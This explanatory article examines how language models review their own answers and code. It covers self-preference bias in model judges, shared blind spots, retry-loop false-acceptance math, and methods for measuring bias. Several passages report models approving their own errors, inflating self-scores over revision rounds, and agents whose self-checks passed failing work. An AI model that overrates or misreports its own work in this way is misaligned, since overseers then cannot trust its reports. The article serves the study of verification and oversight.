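# Self-preference and shared blind spots when language models critique their own work

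## How language models critique their own work

In self-critique, a language model reviews its own answer, code or action. Developers rely on it because human review is slow and expensive. The verdict often determines the next step. For example, a coding agent (a language model with tools for editing files and running programs) may submit its work if the review finds no fault and try again if it finds one. The author is the model that produced the work, and the critic is the model that reviews it. A critic that scores or compares answers is called a judge, and one that only returns "correct" or "incorrect" is called a verifier.

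A language model can approve bad work because the work is its own, or because it lacks what it needs to notice the fault in anyone's work. The result is the same wrong approval, so telling the two causes apart takes some knowledge of how the model writes and what information it has when it reviews.

### From tokens to turns

A language model takes the text so far, called the context, and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how a program generates text by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the context, and computing the probabilities again. The text a model generates therefore becomes input for what it generates next, while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed.

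A verdict comes about in the same way. To classify the mood of a sentence, Jurafsky and Martin have the model compare the probability of "positive" as the next word with that of "negative". A model that reviews a patch (a set of changes to a program) in effect computes

$$P_\theta(\text{correct} \mid c, x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the patch and $c$ for everything else in the context. Many models write out some reasoning before the verdict, and that reasoning then joins $c$. Apart from the luck of the draw in picking tokens, the verdict on a given patch can change only if the weights or the surroundings change.

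Chat systems organize the context as a conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. System messages set general rules, and developer messages add rules from whoever built the application. User messages contain requests and material, assistant messages contain the model's replies, and tool messages contain the output of programs, such as test results. A message is also called a turn, as in "the user's turn" or "the assistant's turn".

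The application assigns these roles, and developers may insert assistant messages that the model never wrote. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a manual for programmers, also allows this. It adds that the interface keeps no memory by default, so the application sends the full conversation again with each request. A model that seems to remember writing a patch therefore, for the most part, just has the patch in an assistant turn of its input. The application could move that patch into a user turn or replace it with someone else's. It could also open a fresh session, a new conversation that contains the work but not the exchange that produced it.

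### Four ways to review one patch

Suppose that, in response to a bug report, the agent writes a patch to add up sales from the first to the last day of a period, inclusive. Its loop begins `for day in range(first, last):`, but Python's `range` excludes its second number, so a report for 1 to 31 March leaves out the 31st. The line should have used `last + 1`. This off-by-one error is one of the most common programming mistakes, and the code containing it looks normal.

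The agent must now decide whether the patch is correct. If it decides the patch is not, the findings go back to the author for another attempt. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a similar loop for mathematical proofs. After each round, one component reads the verification reports and decides whether to continue. If it continues, the author receives its earlier proof and the reports in the next round. If a critic wrongly accepts the work in such a loop, the loop ends with the error uncorrected. Critics also err in the other direction. According to Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work.

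A model can write and review its work in the same turn. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), which compares several of these arrangements on code, uses a prompt that asks for a patch and a rating of it in one response. The model writes the faulty loop and then immediately rates it. Its context contains the bug report, any reasoning that led to the loop, and the loop itself.

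In a later turn of the same conversation, the user asks the model to rate the patch it has already finished. Most of the earlier context remains. The same thing happens whenever somebody types "did you miss anything?" into a chat. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe the hazard in terms of token prediction: "agreement is the easy continuation."

A fresh session of the same model has the same weights but no access to the earlier conversation. It receives the patch in a user turn, with no indication of who wrote it. Whoever sets up the review decides what else to include. Anthropic recommends giving the reviewer the changed lines and some criteria, without the reasoning behind the change. If the criteria leave out the words "both days included", no reviewer can fault the loop, because `range(first, last)` is correct code for a period that excludes its last day. *The Specification as Quality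 Gate* (2026) argues that this is true of AI code review in general, because a reviewer without an outside specification checks the code only against itself and not against its intended purpose.

In the last arrangement, a different model reviews the patch, normally also in a new conversation. The two models have different weights but may have the same or similar training data. Song (2026) cautions in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, an experiment with planted errors, that using a different model doesn't guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors. Models from the same family, meaning different sizes or versions in one developer's line, have even more in common. *The Specification as Quality Gate* lists architecture, training corpus and reward signal (the score that guides the later stages of training) among the things they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across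 Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found substantial correlation between the errors of different models.

| Set-up | Where the patch stands | Weights | Context in common | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same turn | In the response still under way | Same | Everything, including any reasoning before the patch | Same |
| Later turn | In an earlier assistant turn | Same | The conversation so far | Same |
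| Fresh session, same model | In a user turn | Same | The patch, plus any requirements the user passes on | Same |
| Different model | Usually in a user turn | Different | The patch, plus any requirements the user passes on | Overlapping to an unknown degree, more so within a family |

A critic in either of the bottom two rows is a separate critic. The rows differ in more than one way, so comparisons between them are hard to interpret. In Song's experiment, the fresh session of the same model received only the work, while the model reviewing in the original conversation also had the request, so any difference between their results could come from the missing conversation or the missing request. Every reviewer that was a different model also worked outside the original conversation, and some of these models were stronger than others.

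Because applications assign the roles, researchers can separate these factors by placing one model's patch in another model's assistant turn. Khullar and colleagues did this to test whether a model's ratings shift only if it actually wrote the patch. Requests to Anthropic's models after the 4.5 generation fail if they end in a half-written assistant message, so with those models researchers can place another model's patch in an earlier turn but not in the current one.

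A fresh session of the same model can help even though it has the same weights and often less information. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical treatment of systems with several agents, hypothesizes that a fresh context changes how the model processes the evidence it has, without adding outside information. In the notation above, $c$ changes while $\theta$ and $x$ stay fixed. According to the paper, a proper test would run the same verifier prompt on the same work in both the original session and a fresh one.

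A critic that is the same model as the author can also benefit from doing a different job. *VeriHarness* (2026), a paper on checking long tasks, notes that the critic can compare several attempts and look where they disagree, focus on a single claim, or gather evidence that the author never looked for. For the sales function, a quick test can provide that evidence. If the period is a single day, with `first` and `last` both set to 5, the function returns zero whatever the shop sold. But the critic has to think of running this test. *VeriHarness* also acknowledges that shared blind spots can persist when a claim goes unexamined or when the available evidence cannot settle it.

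### Partiality and inability

Researchers first studied whether models could critique their own work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to write summaries and to criticise them. They argued that a model can find flaws it failed to avoid because recognising an error is easier than avoiding it, much as checking a solution is easier than finding one. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries and could use critiques to improve them. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes a critic that OpenAI later trained for ChatGPT's code. Researchers began to ask whether models judge fairly when they started using models to grade other models. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from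 social psychology for the possibility that a judge favours its own answers. Two of their three judges did favour themselves, relative to human raters, but they also favoured some other models, and the researchers concluded that their data could not show whether the judges had this bias. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) has since reported the bias in judges that handle images as well as text.

People often confuse two questions about a model that critiques its own work. The first is whether it treats its own text differently from identical text by someone else, which is called partiality here. The second is whether it could recognize a given error in anyone's text. If it could not, the problem is inability.

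In the faulty loop example, it is easy to distinguish self-preference from a shared blind spot by showing the critic the same patch and bug report twice, with the patch first in the critic's own earlier turn and then in a user's message. If the critic passes the patch as its own but flags it as the user's, it can evidently find the bug, and the patch's position affected its judgment. If it passes the patch both times, self-preference isn't needed to explain the result. The critic may not have considered where `range` stops, or it may be lenient with everyone.

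Khullar and colleagues define self-attribution bias by comparing how a model judges the same action when the conversation implies different authors. They distinguish it from self-preference, which concerns a choice between different outputs. A judge model may prefer its own answers because they are better, as a stronger model's answers more often are.

The identical-text test cannot detect self-preference that comes from the text itself. In a fresh session with no label of authorship, a patch by the critic and a character-for-character copy by a stranger are the same input, so the probabilities of each verdict must also be the same. If a critic still favours its own work in such a session, it must be responding to a style it recognises or to familiar wording. To detect this, researchers need different texts of equal quality, which are much harder to find. Zheng and colleagues could not easily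 rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

A model's own errors are also not a random sample of errors. The agent wrote `range(first, last)` because its weights made that line probable, and the same weights may make the line look right on review. A critic could therefore accept its own mistakes more often than other models' mistakes even if it is impartial. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study using questions about medical images, each critic judged wrong answers from all six models in a fresh context, with the authorship hidden. The analysis controlled for each critic's overall leniency and for how easily critics in general accepted each model's errors. Critics still accepted their own wrong answers more readily. General leniency therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the study leaves open whether the critics responded to familiar text or repeated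 the same misconception.

A model can misjudge an answer even when it has the knowledge to judge it correctly. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary mathematics problem that GPT-4 could solve by itself but graded incorrectly because the answers it was shown misled it. Measurements by Saunders and colleagues suggested that models could sometimes tell that a summary was flawed without describing the flaw. This matters a great deal for an agent, because learning only that its patch is wrong gives it little help in fixing it.

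The remedy depends on why the critique fails. If the conversation makes a model partial to its own patch, presenting the patch in a user turn of a fresh session should be enough, without a second model. If the model is unable to find the flaw, the review needs something the model lacked or didn't use when it wrote the patch. This could be a test to run, a clear statement of the requirement, a reference solution like the ones Zheng and colleagues gave their judge for mathematics, or a different model with different blind spots.

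An and colleagues encountered both self-preference and shared blind spots while building their proof system. A single session that wrote and checked a proof tended to accept its own argument. Their earliest attempts already used separate calls to the same model for writing and checking, but they report informally, without figures, that the verifier still often missed subtle flaws. Their finished system splits the checking into narrower stages and can bring in other models. Even in a run where GPT-5.5 was both author and critic, mathematicians later accepted all 17 proofs that the critic had passed. A model can evidently still review its own work well when the checks are narrow enough, although 17 proofs is a small sample.

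If the first model missed the error only because of where the faulty loop appeared in the conversation, the agent's developers pay for a model they did not need when they send the loop to a second one, and perhaps get a weaker critic. It is worse to open a fresh session of the first model when that model cannot detect the error. The new session will label the loop correct again, and the developers are likely to take this for independent confirmation.

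## What a critic that passes errors does to a retry loop

In the simplest retry loop, the author answers a problem and the critic accepts or rejects the answer. After a rejection, the author starts again from scratch, without comments from the critic. The loop ends at the first acceptance. The quality of the output depends on the author's accuracy $a$, the share $T$ of correct answers that the critic accepts, and the share $F$ of wrong answers that it accepts (the false acceptance rate).

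### The share of accepted answers that are correct

Take an agent that writes 100 patches, 60 of them correct ($a = 0.6$), and a critic with $T = 0.9$ and $F = 0.2$. The critic accepts 54 of the 60 correct patches and 8 of the 40 wrong ones. So 54 of the 62 accepted patches are correct, or 87.1%. In symbols:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{aT}{aT + (1-a)F}$$

If the critic accepts half of the wrong patches ($F = 0.5$) instead of a fifth, it lets through 20 of them, and the share of accepted patches that are correct drops to 54 out of 74, or 73.0%.

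Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, subtract the author's accuracy from this share and call the result verifier gain. It is 27.1 percentage points for the stricter critic above and 13.0 for the laxer one. The subtraction simplifies to

$$\text{gain} = \frac{a(1-a)(T-F)}{aT + (1-a)F}$$

which is positive only if $T$ exceeds $F$. A critic that accepts everything has $T = F = 1$ and adds nothing, although its verdicts on these patches would be right 60% of the time. A critic's plain accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness.

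For a given author, the share of delivered answers that are correct depends only on the ratio of $T$ to $F$. A critic with $T = 0.45$ and $F = 0.1$ also gives 87.1%, but the author needs 3.2 attempts on average instead of 1.6. Rejecting a correct answer only adds time in this kind of loop, because errors reach the output only when the critic accepts them. The lax critic with $F = 0.5$ needs only 1.35 attempts, so developers who judge critics by how fast patches get through would prefer the worse one.

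Lu and colleagues tested whether the gain predicts what real loops achieve by running 144 pairings of author and critic, with up to ten attempts per problem. The gain did predict the results, more closely with ten attempts than with three. They also found larger gains when the two models came from different families.

### Problems the author always gets wrong

The formula assumes the author has the same 60% chance of solving each problem. Suppose instead that the author gives the same wrong answer every time on 30% of problems and is right six times out of seven on the other 70%. Its overall accuracy is still 0.6, and the formula holds after one attempt. But of every 100 problems, the stricter critic sends back 38, including 24 that the author can never solve. With each retry, these unsolvable problems make up a larger share of the problems being retried.

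| Attempts allowed | Accepted answers that are correct, F = 0.2 | Accepted answers that are correct, F = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 66.5% |
| 10 | 69.7% | 64.1% |
| Unlimited | 67.5% | 64.1% |

With unlimited attempts, the critic eventually passes a wrong answer on every hopeless problem, so no critic with a nonzero $F$ can get the share of correct answers above 70%. A critic that never passes an error would accept only correct answers, but the loop would run forever on the hopeless 30%. A limit on attempts makes more sense. With $F = 0.2$ and a limit of three, the loop leaves 16% of the problems without an accepted answer, but the developers know which ones they are.

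The table assumes that the critic judges a repeated wrong answer independently each time. If it always gives the same verdict on the same answer, it passes wrong answers to a fifth of the hopeless problems on the first try and never passes the rest, so unlimited retries do little harm. Real critics are presumably somewhere in between, because sampling makes their verdicts partly random.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this decline in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Their critic was the small set of unit tests (short programs that check code) that comes with HumanEval, a benchmark of programming tasks. They used a larger hidden set of tests to determine which solutions were correct. The share of false acceptances rose with the number of attempts because the models solved the easy tasks early. If accepting a wrong solution does four times as much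 harm as accepting a correct one does good, the best limit is five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing is free.

Stroebl and colleagues also fitted a simple model to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In the fit, 87% of its attempts succeed on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% succeed on hard ones. The tests pass a quarter of its wrong solutions. By the acceptance formula, an accepted solution is then correct 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% on a hard one. Applied to all tasks pooled together, the formula predicts 83.5%, but unlimited retries would yield 71.6%. They also point out that if a stronger model's single attempt is correct more often than a weaker model's accepted answers, no number of retries lets the weaker model match it.

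A critic's false acceptance rate also depends on which agent it is judging. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had separate judge models assess patches whose test results were known. Even on the same tasks, the judges passed failed patches more often when they came from more capable agents, so a rate measured on last year's agent may understate the rate for this year's.

### How often models pass their own errors

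Those critics were tests or separate judges. For self-critique, *Articulate but Wrong* (Reddy, Lolla and Sanku, 2026) measured the false acceptance rate on errors that models had made by themselves. Eleven models converted 60 short functions from Python 2 to Python 3, with three wordings of the instruction for each function. Twenty of the functions contained traps where natural-looking new code silently behaves differently. For instance, dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3. A program compared the results of the old and new code, including their types, and found 262 behaviour-changing errors in 660 attempts on these twenty functions.

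Each model then received the old function and its own conversion in a separate call, with no indication of who had written the conversion, and had to say whether the two behaved the same way. The models endorsed 83 of their 262 errors, or 31.7%, but few individual models were close to that average. Five models endorsed between 20.6% and 100% of their errors, and three of those five account for 70 of the 83 endorsements. According to the text, five other models missed essentially none of their errors, though the per-model results list six at zero. Endorsing no errors doesn't prove that a model reviews well, because a critic that rejects everything also endorses none. Computing a verifier gain would also require knowing how often these models accepted their correct conversions.

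The review took place in a fresh session without an authorship label, so position in the conversation can't explain the endorsements. Lack of knowledge can't explain some of them either. In one review, the model that endorsed all of its errors wrote that division works differently in the two versions of Python, then concluded that the behaviour was unchanged because the code used the same division sign. A retry would not necessarily have helped. Under each of the three instructions, a few functions each went wrong for at least eight of the eleven models. These functions are about as close as real data come to the hopeless problems in the table.

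*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, most of them proofs. Mathematicians graded all 1,860 steps and found 58% correct. On all but a few problems, when the models judged their own solutions, they agreed with the mathematicians on a larger share of steps than they had got right when writing them. This fits the old argument that checking is easier than solving.

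The author's score is a low bar, however. A critic that marks every step as correct gets the same score, since it agrees with the mathematicians on exactly the steps that are correct. A critic beats the author if it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. The models did so by widely different margins. Across solutions by all three authors, GPT-5 rejected 78.7% of wrong steps and Claude Sonnet 4 only 43.7%, while both accepted at least 94% of the correct ones.

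In a retry loop, the critic has to judge the whole solution, and one wrong step makes a solution wrong. The published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were flawless. GPT-5 accepted 36 of these and 10 flawed ones, so 78% of the solutions it accepted were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 41 of the flawless solutions but also 65 flawed ones, so only 39% of the solutions it accepted were correct.

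The separate results for self-review are mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in any other model's. That looks like self-preference, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to find.

### Repeated rounds of revision

Many loops don't start from scratch after a rejection. The author sees the criticism and revises its answer, and now a wrong rejection can do real harm, because the author may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Let $h$ be the chance that this happens to a correct answer the critic rejected, and $r$ the chance that the author repairs a wrong one. After one round the accuracy is

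$$a' = a - a(1-T)h + (1-a)(1-F)r$$

If a model already answers most questions correctly, self-critique can lower its accuracy even when the critic is usually right, because there are more correct answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix.

That happened in an influential early test, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The models answered a question, reviewed their answer, and used the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. On 200 grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. When the researchers instead used the known solutions to stop the loop as soon as an answer was correct, accuracy rose to 97.5%. Using the known solutions sets $T$ to 1 in the equation, so the loss term disappears. Earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on this kind of help.

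The size of the loss depended on the task and on the wording of the critique request. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice commonsense questions, where the wrong options often look plausible and a request to find problems may push the model towards one of them. With a more neutral request to verify the answer, GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a percentage point on the mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues also objected that critique uses several model calls, so it should be compared with other methods that use as many. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 scored 88.2% by majority vote among nine independent attempts, and 83.0% when copies of the model debated using the same number of responses.

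Repeated rounds can also make a model more confident in its work without improving it. In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), Xu, Zhu and colleagues had six models translate text, write sentences from given words and solve mathematics problems, then refine the results for up to ten rounds. The loop kept a new version only if the model scored it higher than the last. The researchers defined self-bias as the model's score minus the true quality. For 50 translations from Yoruba, which a graduate student rated on a 25-point scale, GPT-4's self-bias grew from 8.06 to 14.6 points over ten rounds, and Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6. The student found no measurable improvement in the translations. In one example, GPT-4 raised its score from −11 to a perfect 0 in two revisions, while the human score stayed at −11.

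Xu and colleagues measured this self-bias by comparing the model's scores with the text's true quality. Measuring self-preference would require comparing them with the model's scores for equally good text by others. Self-bias can also grow over the rounds without the model favoring its own text. If the model's scores contain errors and the loop keeps whatever scores highest, it will tend to keep versions that the model overrates. The same study has evidence of this effect without any revision. When Llama 2 7B picked the best of 32 of its own translations, its self-bias was 20.9 points, compared with 8.75 for a single translation. The models' translations did improve when a program with access to a reference translation pointed out the errors without supplying corrections.

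Newer models' scores mostly stay about the same when they revise their own work, whereas older models' scores fell. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models 1,000 problems, from mathematics to law essays, and counted an answer as correct only if it met every item on a checklist. Over five turns of unaided refinement, the models' scores changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points. GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1%. When the models were told which items they had missed, many exceeded 90%, and Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%.

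Lee and colleagues conclude that models can carry out corrections but struggle to find what needs correcting. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, reached 75.8% when it was given the full checklist but not told which items it had failed, compared with 31.3% without the checklist. Part of that gap may be due to missing information rather than poor self-critique, since the checklist also tells the model what the graders want.

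Agents can do better because they can run their work. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. They found the first complete solution in each run, restored the machine to that moment, and applied the official test to compare its result with that of the agent's own checks. The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases. Their checks passed 90.3% of correct solutions and rejected 61.4% of wrong ones. Because most first solutions were wrong, only 51.5% of the solutions that passed the agents' checks were correct.

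Nevertheless, accuracy rose by 25.4 points on average between the first complete solution and the last. The revision equation explains the contrast with GPT-4 on school mathematics. These agents started with many errors to repair and few correct solutions to spoil, and when their checks reported an error, they were right 92.7% of the time. The agents repaired about half of the errors they detected. The errors they missed are harder to fix because nothing in the loop prompts another attempt. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models (2026)* describes agents whose engineering code passed their own checks and, once submitted, failed the independent evaluation.

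## Measuring self-preference apart from quality and difficulty

The simplest way to measure self-preference is to show a judge pairs of answers, one of them its own, and count how often it picks its own. But a model that writes better answers gets a high count without any bias. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of problems and a weaker model solves 40%, independently of each other. Only the first model is right on 48% of the problems, and only the second on 8%. A perfect judge would call the rest ties and pick the first model's answer six times as often as the second's. If that judge is the first model, the count looks like strong self-preference.

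How often a model picks its own work also depends on which model it is compared with. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had the open model Qwen2.5-72B compare its solutions to the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH500 benchmark with those of other models. It picked its own in 86.4% of comparisons with the small model Mistral-7B and in 15.8% of those with GPT-4o. Raw scores are misleading for recent models too. The ten judges in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) scored their own work from 1.09 points above to 0.90 points below other models' work, and the apparent self-preference disappeared under controls.

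### Tasks with a known right answer

If a task has a checkable answer, nobody needs a judge to establish which of two answers is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven others on MATH500, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and on the short Python tasks of MBPP+. The judge could pick either answer or declare a tie. It saw each pair in both orders, and two opposite verdicts counted as a tie. For the problems on which exactly one of the two answers was correct, the researchers computed two shares:

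$$\text{legitimate} = P(\text{own answer correct} \mid \text{judge picks own})$$

$$\text{harmful} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{own answer wrong})$$

Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate share of 97.3% on MATH500 and a harmful share of 86.2%. Both can be high because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one, so most of its votes for itself are correct even if it hardly ever votes for the other answer. A judge that picked itself every time would have a harmful share of 100%, and its legitimate share would equal the share of these problems it had solved. A high legitimate share therefore shows that the model is good at solving the problems, but it is little evidence that the model judges fairly.

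The harmful share of a strong model is also calculated from very few problems. The 86.2% is an average over seven opponents, and for five of them the figure is exactly 100%. The published ratios imply that Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and Mistral-7B was right on at most four of the 500 problems. Against GPT-4o, where there were more such problems, the harmful share was 53.3%.

Across the eleven models, those that wrote better answers were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three benchmarks. But on mathematics and knowledge questions, they also tended to have higher harmful shares. Chen, Wei and colleagues read this as overconfidence that grows with ability. Problem difficulty could also explain it. The problems a strong model gets wrong are hard, and a model that couldn't solve a problem is poorly placed to judge which of two solutions is right, whoever wrote them.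 The harmful share can't separate these explanations because it doesn't measure how the judge treats wrong answers it didn't write.

### Outside judges as a yardstick

Most writing tasks have no answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replaced the key with the majority vote of three outside models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which they called gold judges. Their DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judges give the same answers. In their model of the judge, $\delta$ is the true quality gap in favour of the judge's own answer, $b$ is the bonus the judge adds because the answer is its own, and the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a gap into a probability of winning. Then

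$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

The subtraction can reverse a conclusion. On 500 open-ended requests from the AlpacaEval benchmark, the chat version of Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B. That is higher than the 50.0% Llama gave Qwen, which suggests that Qwen favours itself, but lower than the gold judges' 54.5%, which means that Qwen rated its own answers slightly too low.

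But the DBG score doesn't measure $b$ directly. By the formula, a bonus of 0.5 raises the win rate by 12.2 percentage points if the two answers are equally good, but by only 1.8 points if $\delta$ is 3. Two judges with the same bonus can therefore have very different scores because they faced different opponents.

An impartial judge can also get a high score by guessing. Chen, Wang and colleagues found by far the highest scores among small models, with 41.7% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1% for Qwen2.5-14B, and recommended larger models as judges. A judge that picks at random gives itself a win rate of 50%. If the gold judges give its answers a win rate of 8.3%, its DBG score is the difference, 41.7%. Qwen2.5-0.5B seems to have done something close to this. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* Where the gold judges preferred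 the opponent's answer, Qwen2.5-0.5B voted for its own with an average probability of 49.8%. When they replaced its answer with another model's losing answer, it voted for that one with an average probability of 50.0%. The small model's score is therefore not evidence that it favours itself, although larger models are still the better judges here.

The gold judges also make mistakes. They agreed with the human verdict on 74 of 100 pairs that people had also compared, and the overall win rates differed by three points (66% and 63%). Many large models have DBG scores below three points, which could come from errors in the gold judgments rather than self-preference.

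Chen, Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style. They removed DeepSeek-V3 from the gold panel for this test. With an "attractive" style, the DBG score of the untuned Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7% to 7.2%, and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 3.3% to 1.4%. With a humorous style, the score of the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.4% to 5.9%. This suggests that some of the preference depends on wording. But rewriting may also have narrowed the real gap between a weak model's answers and a strong one's, which would lower the score of a judge that guesses even if it judged the same way as before. The researchers checked that the answers kept roughly the same meaning, but that doesn't rule this out.

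In another test they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same collection of chat dialogues. The resulting models had DBG scores of 2.1% and 1.1%, compared with 6.1% and 7.6% for the chat versions the developers had trained on their own data. Training on the same dialogues probably makes the two models write and judge more alike, which would reduce each one's preference for its own text. This could make one model a less biased critic of the other, but the two may also share more mistakes.

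*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to medical answers. It compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the ranks outside judges give that same answer. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. This could happen without partiality if a model repeats the same misconception when it answers and when it judges.

### Pairs of equal quality

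Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoided the question of which answer is better by using only pairs that are about equally good. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 AlpacaEval requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then judged its own answers against equal ones by other models, in both orders. The researchers counted how often it picked its own answer both times ($\rho$). As a baseline, they took two equally good answers by other models, designated one of them, and counted how often the judge picked that one both times ($\rho_{\text{null}}$). The bias is the difference:

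$$\beta = \rho - \rho_{\text{null}}$$

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a Chinese open model, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the designated one in 43.4%, a bias of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3% and the designated one in 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three were close to zero. Some of these models could barely judge the answers, doing little better than chance even when one was clearly better. Of the thirteen models that picked the better answer in at least 80% of these easy cases, six favoured their own answers by more than eight points, four disfavoured them by more than eight, and three were in between. Models that wrote better answers were not consistently more or less biased.

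Equal quality is hard to establish this precisely. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the permitted gap. Human experts agreed with the labels "equal" and "unequal" on 79.8% of a set of cases that Yang and colleagues had chosen to be difficult. Random scoring errors should largely cancel out over the thousand or more pairs per judge, but systematic errors would not. If GPT-5 and Gemini both underrate LongCat's answers, LongCat will appear to favour itself even when it judges them correctly.

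The baseline, as Yang and colleagues define it, can't remove the effect of general preferences, such as one for long answers, though they intended it to. It counts every pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict when the order changes. LongCat's baseline of 43.4% means that it gave the same verdict on 86.8% of pairs. Subtracting the baseline corrects for erratic judging, but if LongCat favors long answers and also writes them, that preference still contributes to the 30.7 points.

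### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues compare how a judge treats its own bad answers with how it treats other models' bad answers to the same questions. They begin by splitting the overall bias into two parts. Let $w$ be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better, $L$ the average probability that it votes for its own answer in those cases, and $H$ the average probability that it does so when its own answer is worse. The judge's win rate for itself minus its true win rate is then

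$$wL + (1-w)H - w = (1-w)H - w(1-L)$$

The first term on the right is undeserved credit, and the second is merit that the judge failed to recognise. The two can cancel out. With $w = 0.9$, $L = 0.95$ and $H = 0.45$, both terms are 0.045, so the overall bias is zero even though the judge votes for its own answer 45% of the time when that answer is worse. Because the DBG score has this weakness, Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on $H$, which resembles the harmful share but uses vote probabilities instead of firm verdicts.

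Suppose the answer to a problem is 12. The judge answered 15, the opponent answered 12, and the judge votes for its own solution with probability 0.6. The researchers now replace the judge's solution with a wrong one by another model, the stand-in, and leave the problem and the opponent's solution unchanged. If the judge votes for the stand-in's solution with probability 0.5, only 0.1 of the original 0.6 depends on whose solution it was. For a judge's vote probability $s$, the difference on problem $x$ is

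$$\Delta(x) = s(x, \text{own}, \text{opponent}) - s(x, \text{stand-in}, \text{opponent})$$

If several other models also got the problem wrong, the second term averages over all of them. The mean of $\Delta$ over all problems is the judge's excess preference for its own answers. A paired t-test divides this mean by its standard error, $\text{SD}(\Delta)/\sqrt{N}$, to check whether it is reliably above zero. Each pair of votes concerns the same problem and the same opponent, so a problem that is hard to judge raises both probabilities, and this effect largely cancels in the difference.

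The researchers applied this test to 37,448 pairs from four earlier studies, including both Chen et al. studies. The results cover 54 combinations of judge and dataset. In the selection below, the stand-in column is the own-answer rate minus the excess.

| Judge and dataset | Vote for own inferior answer | Vote for stand-in's inferior answer | Excess (points) | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
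| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 | 129 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | 324 |
| GPT-4, CNN news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |

On average, the control accounts for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. This is the mean percentage reduction across 50 of the 54 combinations, excluding the four on news summaries. Some reductions exceed 100% because the excess is negative. Averaging percentage points across the same 50 combinations gives a similar result, with judges voting for their own inferior answers 38.8% of the time and an excess of 4.8 points. Among all 54 combinations, the excess was positive and statistically significant in 28 and zero or negative in 21.

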